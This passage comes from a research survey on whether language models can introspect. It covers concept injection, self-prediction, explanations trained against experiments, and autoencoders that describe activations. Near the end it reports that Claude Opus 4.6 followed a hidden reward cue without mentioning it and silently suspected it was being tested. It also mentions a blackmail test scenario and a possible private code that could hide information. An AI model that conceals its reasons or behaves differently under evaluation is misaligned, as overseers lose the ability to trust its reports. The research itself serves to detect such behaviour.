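The improvement on untrained preferences matters most in practice, because people who train weights into a model already know them. It is also harder to interpret. The trained weights were random, so a model could not guess them. But a model's ordinary idea of what Jean Valjean wants from a cereal is probably close to other models' ideas, so another model might have stated the untrained weights nearly as well. Some of the improvement could also come from learning to express preferences as numbers on this scale.

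Plunkett and colleagues call the weights a description of the internal processes that drive a decision, but they calculated the actual weights entirely from the models' choices, without examining activations. A network could make those choices by multiplying and adding, by comparing the condos one attribute at a time, or by recalling similar pairs from its training, and the same weights might summarise all three methods. "Ceiling height counts twice as much as floor area" can therefore be an accurate coarse description of how the choices depend on the options, and help predict the next choice, without identifying the method. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models found the weights by introspection. Training on the choices may, as a side effect, have taught the models to state the weights.

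### Models predicting themselves

If a model has privileged access to its own processing, it should be able to predict its own behaviour better than an equally capable outsider can. Binder and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training models to predict properties of their own answers, and found that each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models could.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) introduces Introspect-Bench, a broader set of tests that needs no special training. In one task, a model has to name a particular word, such as the third, that it would write in reply to a prompt. In another, it predicts which side of an ethical dilemma it would take after reasoning step by step. In a third, the model sees its own reply and has to pick which of several similarly worded questions produced it. In the last, the model writes ten clues to a secret word,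 and a fresh copy of the model tries to guess the word. For the predictions, the model has to answer without written reasoning, so that it can't write out its reply and read it.

On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time (p = 0.021). The secret-word task was less informative than others because nearly every model guessed more than 90% of the words, which left little room to detect an advantage.

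The outsiders in this comparison were also at a disadvantage because they hadn't been trained on the other model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues made the comparison fairer by training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same records of how one of them responded to edited prompts, then repeating the process with records of the other's responses. Each model predicted the other's responses as well as the other model predicted its own. Both models are small, and larger ones might do better, but the result suggests that some apparent self-knowledge is just familiarity with how a model behaves.

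Even a clear advantage in predicting its own answers would not show that a model knows how it works. Plunkett and colleagues, following Binder's group, point out that a model can predict its answer by computing it and then extracting what the question asks for. To name the third word of its reply, it may start working out the reply internally and pick out that word. No other model can do this as well, because no other model has the same network to run. But a model can run its network without having a description of how the network works.

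Naphade and colleagues' own experiments show that a model may need little self-knowledge to predict its behaviour correctly. They trained Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to certain prompts with arbitrary words. It could then also answer questions about what its first word would be, though they had never trained it on such questions. The model had learned to associate each prompt with a word, and that association could produce both the word and the prediction.

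A similar explanation may apply to the ethical dilemmas. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to predict the view it would reach after careful reasoning, its prediction was closer to the view it eventually reached than its immediate answer was. In a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, asking for a prediction spread the network's attention more evenly over the text at one late layer, which accounted for 23.9% of the shift in that model's answer. The researchers suggest that the wider spread produces a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, the prediction may be closer because the model has thought about the dilemma a little more, not because it has consulted a model of itself.

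Claude 3.5 Haiku could correctly predict its answer to 36 + 59 and still wrongly say that it had carried the one.

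## Testing whether a report depends on the internal state it describes

A report is grounded if it depends causally on the state it describes, so that changing the state changes the report. An accurate report isn't necessarily grounded. A chatbot that has answered questions about sourdough for ten minutes may well be right when it says it is thinking about bread, but anyone who had read the conversation would have guessed the same. To test for grounding, researchers change the internal state, keep the text the same, and check whether the report changes.

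Without a test of whether a model's report depends on the internal state it describes, inference from the text can be mistaken for self-knowledge. In 2025, Ji-An and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a series of short statements, such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried", with labels computed from the model's own activations. The model learned to predict the labels of new statements, and the researchers took this as evidence of introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, trained simple classifiers on the words of the statements alone, and these predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. When Singh and colleagues used labels that still came from the activations but were unrelated to the statements' meaning, the model did little better than if it had always chosen the more common label.

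### Four criteria

Lindsey counts a self-report as introspective only if it meets four criteria. The first two are accuracy, meaning that the description is true, and grounding. The third is internality, which requires the state to influence the report inside the model and not through text the model has already written. The fourth is metacognitive representation, which requires the model to register that it is in the state, before or while reporting it, and not merely to turn the state into words.

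A model trained to call itself a transformer gives an accurate report, but the report isn't grounded. Gemini's inference about its temperature fails on internality because it relied on a sentence that anyone could read. The model that completes its sentence with "love" because someone steered it meets the first three criteria but fails the fourth.

Lindsey has no direct test for the fourth criterion, so he tests it indirectly by asking the model whether it notices an unexpected thought. Steering a model toward "love" makes it more likely to say "love", but there is no obvious reason it should make the model more likely to answer "yes". If the model answers "yes", it has probably processed the state further.

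### How concept injection works

To obtain a pattern for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations just before it replied. He then subtracted the average activations for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". The remainder, called a concept vector, should represent bread rather than the general process of answering a request.

In a new conversation, he told the model that he could inject thoughts into its activations and would do so on some trials. He then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. From just before the question until the end of the reply, he added the concept vector to the residual stream at one layer:

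h′ = h + αv,

where h is the model's own vector at that position, v is the concept vector and α is the strength of the injection. On control trials he added nothing. The text was the same in both cases.

A second model graded the replies. A trial counted as a success only if the tested model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. The order matters because a model that has just written "bread" for no reason could infer from its own text that something was wrong.

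Lindsey tested nine Claude models with 50 concepts. The best two, Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best settings, which for Opus 4.1 were a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and a strength of 2 or 4. In 100 control trials, none of the standard models reported an injection. When he injected a concept at later layers, the model sometimes mentioned it without reporting anything odd, or reported something odd only after mentioning it. The model did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

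The false-alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate. Suppose two models each go through 100 trials with an injection and 100 without:

| | Says "yes" with an injection | Says "yes" without one | Share of "yes" answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| Model B | 60 | 55 | 52% |

Model B detects three times as many injections as Model A, but its "yes" answers are correct only slightly more often than a coin toss would be. It says "yes" just five more times on trials with an injection than on trials without one, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Model A's result is much better evidence of grounding. However, its "no" answers are very weak evidence that no injection occurred, because 80 of the 180 come from trials with an injection.

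*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case like Model B. Before post-training, Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in about 40% of the trials that had one and 42.3% of the trials that didn't.

An injection might also make a model say "yes" to anything. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no". The injections did not make it say "yes" more often. He also considered whether the model might claim an injection because doing so gave it a chance to mention bread. When he told Opus 4.1 that it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, it still detected 18% of injections.

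The result depends on the prompt, though. When Lindsey didn't explain the experiment and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%. Only 2 of the 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised what was happening.

### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected between 3.6% and 53.9% of injections and Llama between 4.3% and 31.7%, counting only coherent replies. Neither model gave a false alarm, but Qwen had only 30 control trials and Llama only 50, so the true rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%.

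The models were much worse at naming the concept. Even at its best layer, Qwen named it correctly 13.9% of the time. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it answered "apple" 74.8% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. The wrong answers tended to be common, concrete, pleasant words whatever the injected concept was. A model with partial access to the concept should instead produce near misses, such as "cake" for "bread".

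Two further experiments separated detection from naming. In one, Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the model began to reply. The model then named the concept far less often but still detected the injection about as often. In the other, they replaced the model's "Ok" earlier in the conversation with the concept word, such as "Bread". At one layer this raised Qwen's correct naming from 6.1% to 23.8%, while its detection rate rose by at most 11.4 percentage points at any layer. They conclude that the models notice something unusual but name the right concept only because the continuing injection makes them more likely to say the word.

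The report "I detect an injected thought about bread" therefore makes two claims, that a thought was injected and that it was about bread, and the evidence for them differs. The detection seems to depend on the injection in a way that goes beyond putting a state into words. Naming bread may be no better evidence of this than the answer from the model that completes its sentence with "love".

Lederman and Mahowald also used tougher controls for a tendency to answer "yes". At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. Even at a layer and strength where its answers distinguished the two well, it answered "yes" in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than that, so a bias toward "yes" doesn't explain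 all its detections, but it probably explains some.

### An altered state or an odd prompt

In Lindsey's experiment, "my activations have been altered" and "my state is unusual" are true on the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims by adding trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, without altering its activations.

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could tell injections from ordinary trials, but they often called the obsession prompts injections too. This mistake alone doesn't count heavily against them, because they could answer only "injection" or "nothing", and the prompt had certainly affected them. Singh and colleagues then added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed at about chance and favored "altered activations", while Qwen mostly chose "nothing". Gemma 3 27B also passed the test with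 two answers but failed the one with three.

The models' reports may be grounded in the same limited sense as a smoke alarm's sound, which depends on smoke but doesn't show whether the smoke came from burnt toast or a house fire. Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection tests for privileged access, because the text gives no clue about the injection, but they think introspection also requires a representation that is about the model's own representations. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large would detect injections reliably, but nobody would say that it monitored anything.

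An alarm of this kind would also fall well short of an attention schema. The agent in the ball game needed a rough estimate of where its spotlight was, and a signal that something was unusual wouldn't have helped it much.

### Causal bypassing

An experimenter can also change both a state and the report of it when the report doesn't depend on the state. Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett call this causal bypassing. Suppose someone trains a model to take risks, and the model then says it likes risks. The training may have taught it to take risks and, separately, to say that it likes them. Different training would then have changed both the behavior and the report, so the report would seem to depend on the behavior even if neither affected the other.

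Concept injection is open to the same objection when the model names the injected concept, because a vector for "bread" can produce the word "bread" directly. The objection is weaker when the model detects that an injection has occurred. According to Macar and colleagues, Morris and Plunkett consider detection the strongest existing test against causal bypassing, because a vector for "bread" has no direct connection with the idea of an injection.

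The objection also applies to the models that Plunkett and colleagues trained to choose condos for Macbeth, which could afterwards state the weights behind their choices. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated that experiment with Qwen3-32B and looked for a shared cause inside the model. Early in training, the model's choices already followed the intended weights, with a correlation of 0.82, but its stated weights correlated at only 0.25 with the ones it used. Later in training, the correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to state weights.

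Atkinson and colleagues then trained small additions to the early and late versions on new characters, one character at a time. They kept 32 pairs in which only the late version's addition reported its weights accurately. For each addition, they measured how much every part contributed to making choices and to stating weights, then compared the two patterns on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. Stating weights depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in the others.

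We would expect this difference if the accurate reports and the choices depended on the same stored preferences. But every model that reported accurately came from the late version, so longer training could explain some of the resemblance. A similarity of 0.34 is also low enough that the reports and the choices could quite possibly have separate causes.

### Changes that the models did not report

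*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports over 78,000 measurements on eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, and found no useful ability to detect changes in their own computation. Each model received an ordinary test question while Ferrara altered one internal component, for example by setting it to zero or replacing its activations. The model then had to say whether its computation had changed. Ferrara compared these answers with those from sham runs, in which he altered nothing.

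The score is the probability that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen sham run, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the result was 0.5007. In one set of runs, Qwen2.5-7B always answered that nothing had changed. Mistral-7B reported a change in about 95% of altered runs and 90% of sham runs.

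The test could detect a real ability. After training on this kind of alteration, a version of Qwen2.5-7B correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones. The untrained models couldn't report the alteration, much as people can't report the blood flow in their own brains, even though the models' activations contained information about it. At the layer where the alteration occurred, a linear probe detected it with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral-7B. At later layers, the probes made no mistakes on 48 test cases.

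Ferrara also asked the models how confident they were in their answers. Qwen2.5-7B's confidence ratings carried some information about whether a run had been altered, even when its answers were wrong. When it answered that nothing had changed, its average confidence was 0.86 in sham runs, where that was correct, and 0.62 in altered runs, where it was not.

Ferrara's result contradicts Lindsey's less directly than it may seem to. Most of Ferrara's alterations were not concepts with names, and Ferrara's models were much smaller than those of Lederman and Mahowald. The 11,216 pairs came from just two of the eight models, each with about 7 billion parameters. The comparison of all eight produced only 508 usable pairs, partly because some models seldom answered in the required format. The evidence that models couldn't report such changes is therefore very strong for the first two but fairly weak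 for the other six.

### Inside the models that do report

Macar and colleagues used 500 concepts to study how Gemma 3 27B detects injections, and traced two groups of features involved. "Gate" features make the model more likely to answer "no" and are most active when there is no injection, so the model answers "no" by default. "Evidence carriers" are features in earlier layers that respond to an injection and suppress the gates, which makes "yes" more likely. There are hundreds of thousands of these, each sensitive to changes in its own direction. When the researchers injected a concept but reset the leading gates to the values they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

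Macar and colleagues also tested whether injections merely push the model toward "yes". If a vector works because it points toward "yes", the opposite vector should point toward "no". They took pairs of concepts that the model detected easily and injected the difference between their vectors, first in one direction and then in the other. In 23.3% of pairs, the model reported an injection both times, which a simple push toward "yes" can't explain.

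Post-training seems to build this mechanism. The gates' characteristic pattern was much weaker in Gemma before post-training, and in OLMo 3.1 32B, false alarms dropped to about zero only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Post-training may also teach models to deny having thoughts, which would suppress correct reports and partly explain low detection rates. When the researchers removed the pattern of activations that produces refusals, Gemma's detection rate at a low injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%.

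The gates and evidence carriers are much more elaborate than the rule Singh and colleagues imagined, but they seem to do a similar job. They combine many weak signs that something is unusual into a single "yes" or "no". Macar and colleagues found that naming the concept relies on largely different mechanisms in later layers, which is consistent with Lederman and Mahowald's results.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models a task they couldn't solve through a bias toward "yes". The prompt contained ten labelled tokens. The researchers injected a concept at one of them or at none, and the model had to give the label of the affected token or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't infer the answer from text it had already written.

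Llama-3.1-8B found the right position in 44.3% of trials with an injection, Qwen3-4B in 54.5% and Gemma 3 12B in 66.0%, averaged over six ways of labelling the tokens. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. Without an injection, Qwen and Gemma correctly answered "none" in almost 90% of trials, but Llama did so in only 62.8%. The researchers had selected the concepts because the models located them well, so accuracy would probably be lower for a typical concept.

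Zou and colleagues found that the answer depended on two groups of attention heads, each of which computes one of the model's many sets of attention weights. 32 "gate heads" affected whether the model reported a position at all, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer affected which position it reported. In some tests, the gate heads' outputs came from a run with an injection at one position, and the router heads' outputs came from a run with an injection at another. The models reported the injection position from the router heads' run 38% to 40% of the time, and the one from the gate heads' run no more than 5% of the time.

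A vector for "bread" has no natural connection with the number 7, so it is hard to explain these answers as a direct effect of the injection on the model's word choice. Zou and colleagues also reject the contrast between detecting anomalies and introspecting. They count detecting an internal change as a form of introspective access if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change. Singh and colleagues require more, so the two groups disagree partly about what to call introspection.

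Finding the position of an injection may also be easier than it sounds. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered OLMo 3 32B's activations at one of nine numbered sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. They tested versions saved at different points in pretraining and compared the answers with those of a linear probe that read the model's activations at the point where it had to answer.

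Very early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, no better than guessing. By the end of pretraining, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. The information was available almost from the start, but the model learned to report it much later. Even before training, when the network's parameters were random, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. The way a transformer moves information leaves traces of an alteration later in the text, so a model that reports the alteration's position may only be reading one very accessible signal.

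The model's success also depended heavily on which layer the researchers changed. At the same strength, its accuracy was 89.6% for changes at the first layer but 37.7% a few layers later. A single poor score, such as any of those in Ferrara's tests, therefore can't show that a model is unable to report changes in general. Rubin's model had no post-training, whereas Macar and colleagues found that models gave reliable "yes" or "no" answers only with post-training. These findings can both be right, because Rubin's model only had to pick one of nine sentences, which doesn't require judging whether anything happened.

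### Imposed states and natural ones

Nobody injects concepts into a model in ordinary use, and Lindsey warns that his results may not carry over to more natural conditions. His test with the inserted word "bread" is somewhat closer to ordinary use, since users sometimes write part of a model's response themselves and it is useful for the model to notice. Injecting the concept made the model accept the word as its own only when he injected it before the word appeared, so the model seems to check the word against what it was about to output. The injection worked best slightly past the middle of the model and had no such effect two thirds of the way through, where the model was best at detecting injected thoughts, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

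Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, studied reports of natural states. Proprioception is the sense by which people know where their limbs are without looking, and it helps keep the body schema up to date. Geiping argues that proprioception is a better model for this research than introspection, because an arm has a position whether or not anyone reports it, and other people can check that position.

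The main example is routing. In some language models, certain layers contain many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them to process each token. The main model in the study, LFM2.5-8B, has 32 experts in each of these layers and uses four per token. A typical question was which expert the router in layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat". The visible text doesn't contain the answer, but an experimenter can look it up.

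Geiping trained the model to answer such questions. Because training changes the routing, the correct answer was always taken from the model's current state. For comparison, a lookup table gave the most common answer in training for the same word and layer.

| What the model had to report | Guessing | Lookup table | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest-ranked expert | 3.1% | 19.0% | 62.8% |
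| The likeliest next token, other than the one that followed | under 0.01% | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| How uncertain its prediction was | 5.6% | 21.8% | 53.8% |
| The layer at which its prediction settled | 4.2% | 40.2% | 42.1% |
| The leading expert's share of the routing weight | 1.0% | 5.6% | 8.4% |

The model learned to report the first three far more accurately than the lookup table, but was barely more accurate than the table on the last two. But accuracy alone doesn't show that a report depends on the internal state it describes, because the model could be working out which expert usually handles a word like "cat" in similar sentences.

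Rounding errors provide a natural test because they can change the model's internal state while the text stays the same. The calculations come out very slightly differently when a computer processes a text together with others instead of alone. If two experts are almost tied, this can change which one ranks first. The trained model usually named one of the two, but when the order had changed, it could only guess which had come first. The difference may have been too small to leave a usable trace, or the model may have been inferring the likely experts without registering the actual choice.

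Geiping also overrode the model's routing. In most versions of this test, the model's reports were still right more often than chance, which suggests that they depend somewhat on the actual routing. They were no better than chance when a random expert replaced the highest-ranked one. A random replacement is the hardest to infer from the text, so this failure is some evidence that the reports rely on inference.

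The comparison with the body schema is also incomplete on usefulness. People use their sense of limb position to move, but Geiping's model showed no clear improvement on maths problems or at following instructions, though these tasks require little information about its routing. The model may have accurate information about its routing but not use it.

A model that correctly names the expert that processed "cat" shows that it can report a fact about its processing, but it hasn't described what the expert did with the word. Similarly, suppose researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's feature for adding 6 and 9 with its feature for adding 9 and 9, and Claude then said that it had added 9 and 9 to make 18 and carried the one. The explanation would reflect the change inside the model but still describe a method that Claude hadn't used.

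## Training a model to describe itself

Claude 3.5 Haiku probably learned from people's explanations of addition to say that it carries the one. A developer could instead measure what happens inside a model and train it to report the results. Whether this works depends on what the training rewards. If the model's descriptions are checked against experiments on its network, it can score well only by describing the network correctly or guessing well. A grader who sees only the text may reward a description because it sounds right.

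### Experiments as an answer key

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer three kinds of question. The first was what a feature responds to. The explaining model received the feature's pattern of activity in place of a word in its prompt and had to reply with a description such as "city names". The second was what would happen if, for example, researchers replaced some of the activations for "Paris is the capital of" with those for "Rome is the capital of". The third was whether removing a hint would change a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, and what the new answer would be.

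Researchers can find the right answers to the last two kinds of question by making the change and running the model. For features, Li and colleagues used existing descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public database. To score a new description, they had another model read it and predict how strongly the feature would respond to each word in sample texts. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real responses, multiplied by 100. They trained the explainers only on features, but also tested them on whole activations and on the difference between two activations. Everything the explainers describe in this table comes from Llama 3.1 8B.

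| Explainer | New features | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, its predecessor | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with a better translation | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Copying the description of the most similar training feature in the same layer | 29.4 | 40.7 | 28.6 |

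Llama 3.1 70B was worse than Llama 3.1 8B at describing the 8B model on all three tests, even though it is about nine times as large. Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals. But the other models received the same activations as Llama 3.1 8B, so the 70B model's difficulty was in interpreting them. Its own activations are longer lists of numbers, so it needed an extra component to translate the smaller model's activations into its format. When the researchers trained this component beforehand, the 70B model caught up on features, though not on the other two tests. Llama 3 8B, a different but closely related model, matched Llama 3.1 8B on all three tests. The advantage seems to come from having an internal format similar to that of the model being described, which is always the case when a model describes itself.

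That familiarity helps a model learn to describe itself from few examples. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% of its final score on new features, as graded by another model. With the same share, Qwen3-8B reached only 35% of its final score, which was lower than Llama's.

Each model also predicted the results of swapped activations in its own network better than the other model did. Qwen3-8B predicted the exact result of swaps in its own network 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. For swaps in Llama, Llama was right 48.6% of the time and Qwen 41.7%. Without training, neither model got more than about 5% of its own right. However, when the researchers trained explainers without showing them the swapped-in activation, Qwen still scored 59.9% on itself and Llama 45.2% on itself. An explainer could therefore get most of the correct answers from the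 sentence and the location of the swap, without reading the activation.

Qwen was better than Llama at predicting how removing a hint would affect Llama's answer. Qwen was exactly right 33.1% of the time, compared with 18.2% for Llama, which had scored 21.0% before training. Llama's predictions of its new answer were no better than random choices among the four options. Li and colleagues point out that each explainer still described itself better than it described the other model, but this is a weaker kind of self-knowledge and wouldn't help someone who wanted the best available explanation of Llama. Training clearly helped Qwen predict its own answers, raising its score from 30.2% to 62.7%. Before training, it had predicted a changed answer only 0.4% of the time, rather like the reasoning models that left planted hints out of their reasoning.

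In all these experiments, the explainer was a further-trained copy of the model it described. The extra training can change how the copy behaves, so a copy that describes the original perfectly might be wrong about itself.

### Explanations that keep up with the model

Li lists keeping explanations up to date during training as an open problem. Explanations that were correct at the start may be out of date by the end, and producing new ones throughout would take a lot of resources. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that a model can learn to describe its current behaviour from explanations of its old behaviour, or even of another model's behaviour.

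They first recorded how Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint such as "Hint: A". They then trained it to say how its answer would change if someone removed the hint. The training minimised

loss = error in the explanations + λ × drift in behaviour,

where drift measures how far the model's ordinary answers have moved from those of the original, and λ sets how much this counts. The penalty reduced the drift but didn't eliminate it.

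Suppose the original model answers B to a question without a hint but switches to A when a hint says A. After training, it answers B either way. If it had only learned to repeat the explanations it was trained on, it would say that removing the hint changes its answer from A to B. Guo and colleagues found that the trained model usually said its answer would stay the same, which was now true. Its explanations matched its own behaviour about 88% of the time and the original model's behaviour 78.5% of the time. When the two models behaved differently, its explanations matched its own behaviour in 79% of cases.

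The effect also appeared in two other tasks. In one, the model judged Reddit posts in which people described their own conduct, and was asked how a change in the framing would affect its verdict. Its answers matched its current behaviour in 82% of conflicts. In the other, it was asked whether it would still refuse or comply with a request if the user's stated role were removed, and its answers matched its current behaviour in 63% of conflicts.

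Guo and colleagues tested whether the trained model's behaviour had become easier to describe. They trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on correct explanations of the first model's new behaviour, and the copy described that behaviour correctly 78.5% of the time. The first model described itself more accurately, though it had never been trained on explanations of its new behaviour.

The effect disappeared when λ was zero, which removed the penalty for changes in behaviour. The trained model then described the original better than it described itself. During training, its ordinary answers with and without the hint both matched the original's only about 54% of the time, compared with about 86% when the penalty applied.

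This could mean that the model has to stay close to the original, or only that the explanations it learns from have to stay roughly true of it. Guo and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities by rewriting the explanations at every step of training, so that a chosen share were true of the model at that moment and the rest were wrong at random. When at least 70% were true, the trained model learned to describe itself more accurately than it described the original. At 60% or below, it described both poorly. The model had drifted about equally far from the original in every case, so the difference depended on how many of the training explanations were currently true.

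A plausible reason is that the model has two ways to learn the task. It can learn what the original model would have done on each sort of question, or it can work out its own answer without the hint and report that. The second way reuses abilities the model already has, and it also gives mostly correct answers if most of the explanations are true of the model. Guo and colleagues found some evidence for this reuse. They copied activations from one question to another at many places in the network and measured the effect on the model's answer and its explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 in the model that described itself better and 0.53 in the model trained without the drift penalty.

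The 70% threshold is unlikely to be a general rule. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen on explanations of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour while keeping its ordinary answers close to the original Qwen's. The two models' correct explanations agreed on only 53% of questions. Qwen still described itself better than it described either original model, though its accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%. The researchers also found evidence against their hypothesis when they varied the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. They say their account of when the effect occurs is incomplete.

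If the effect holds more widely, developers could use it to notice unintended results of other training. Guo and colleagues taught a model answers to nonsense questions while training it to explain its behaviour on ordinary ones. In 90.5% of cases, the model then correctly described how a hint affected its answers to the nonsense questions, though it had not been trained to explain them. In another test, they added to the training friendly, empathetic conversations of a kind that makes models more likely to agree with users, and the model's explanations shifted along with its behaviour.

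As in other tests of self-prediction, the model can predict its answer by running its own network, without knowing how it arrives at that answer. The training also fails if the model's behaviour hardly varies. A model that refuses almost every harmful request, whatever the user's role, can learn to say "my answer wouldn't change" every time and nearly always be right.

### Text from which a network can rebuild an activation

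All these methods need someone to work out the correct descriptions in advance. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a method that doesn't require this. They train two networks, both starting as copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation from that model and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The second is trained to rebuild the activation from this description alone. A description gets a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original.

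The measure of success is

share recovered = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation).

If activations have an average squared distance of 10 from their mean and the rebuilt activations have an average squared error of 3, the share recovered is 0.7. Always guessing the mean would score 0. The networks that Anthropic's researchers trained for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

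The text can score well on this measure without being true. The two networks could develop a private code in which "Tuesday" stands for bread, and the second network could still rebuild the activations. In some early experiments, the text became gibberish while the share recovered went up. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both networks on readable text from Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to read a passage and describe what a language model would be thinking about at the end of it. They also penalised the describing network for straying too far from its earlier style. They then looked for a hidden code by rewording the descriptions, changing the order of their points and translating them into French. These changes should have destroyed any information held in the exact choice of words, but the second network could still rebuild the activations nearly as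 well. Its success therefore seems to depend mostly on what the descriptions mean.

A description can be useful and still be false. Suppose an activation represents the general subject of Korean royal history. If the description names the wrong Korean chronicle, the second network will still reconstruct roughly the right activation, because the activations for the two chronicles are probably similar. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found errors like this. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included a reference to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a set of royal annals that the text didn't mention. For a poem about a rabbit, the descriptions referred to earlier lines that didn't exist.

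Such false claims were common, and they didn't become rarer as the rebuilding improved. They were usually related to the text. Claims about the text's general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. On average, deleting a true claim from a description harmed the rebuilding more than deleting a false one, but this is a poor way to check any single claim. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

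Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about what the model is thinking this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore edited some descriptions, converted both the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's processing. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, and also replaced the mentions of "habit" and carrots. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

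In another test, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a line of code in the instructions implied a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the description of an activation early in the prompt did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in that description and applied the difference to the model, it gave odd numbers much more often. This is better evidence than the mouse example, because adding the idea of a mouse might directly make the model more likely to write "mouse", whereas neither "reward" nor "penalty" is a number. However, the model's behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

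The method can also reveal things a model doesn't say. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They counted a transcript if the description of any of 50 randomly chosen tokens referred to a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts met this standard, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced a suspicion. Among real coding sessions, 2 of 50 (4%) met it, and both were conversations about designing tests. More realistic prompts tended to lower the count. These results suggest that the descriptions track something about the model's suspicions, but they don't establish how strong the suspicions are. In a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the descriptions revealed suspicion less often than the model voiced it, apparently because the random tokens tended to miss the relevant passage.

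The describing network begins as a copy of the model, but training turns it into a separate network that reads one activation at a time. This training doesn't make the original model better at describing itself. The describing network reports what an activation contains, but Fraser-Taliante and colleagues say it can't reveal the algorithm a model is carrying out. For example, it might report that one of Claude's activations contains "a sum near 92" without revealing how Claude combined this with the last digit.

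### Networks that become easier to model

So far, training has changed the description to fit the network. It can also work the other way, because a network that has to predict itself may do better by becoming more predictable. Premakumar and colleagues, in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (2024), trained networks to classify images or text and, at the same time, to predict their own internal activations. The training combined the two tasks:

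loss = error in classification + w × error in self-prediction,

where w is the weight on self-prediction.

Training a network to predict its own activations might change the network. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 for half the inputs and 10 for the rest. If the network can't predict which it will be, its best prediction is 5, and the average squared error is 25. Training could reduce this error by improving the network's predictions. It could also change the unit so that its activation is always 0 or 2, in which case predicting 1 gives an error of 1. The classification task limits how far this can go, since a network whose activations never varied couldn't distinguish one image from another.

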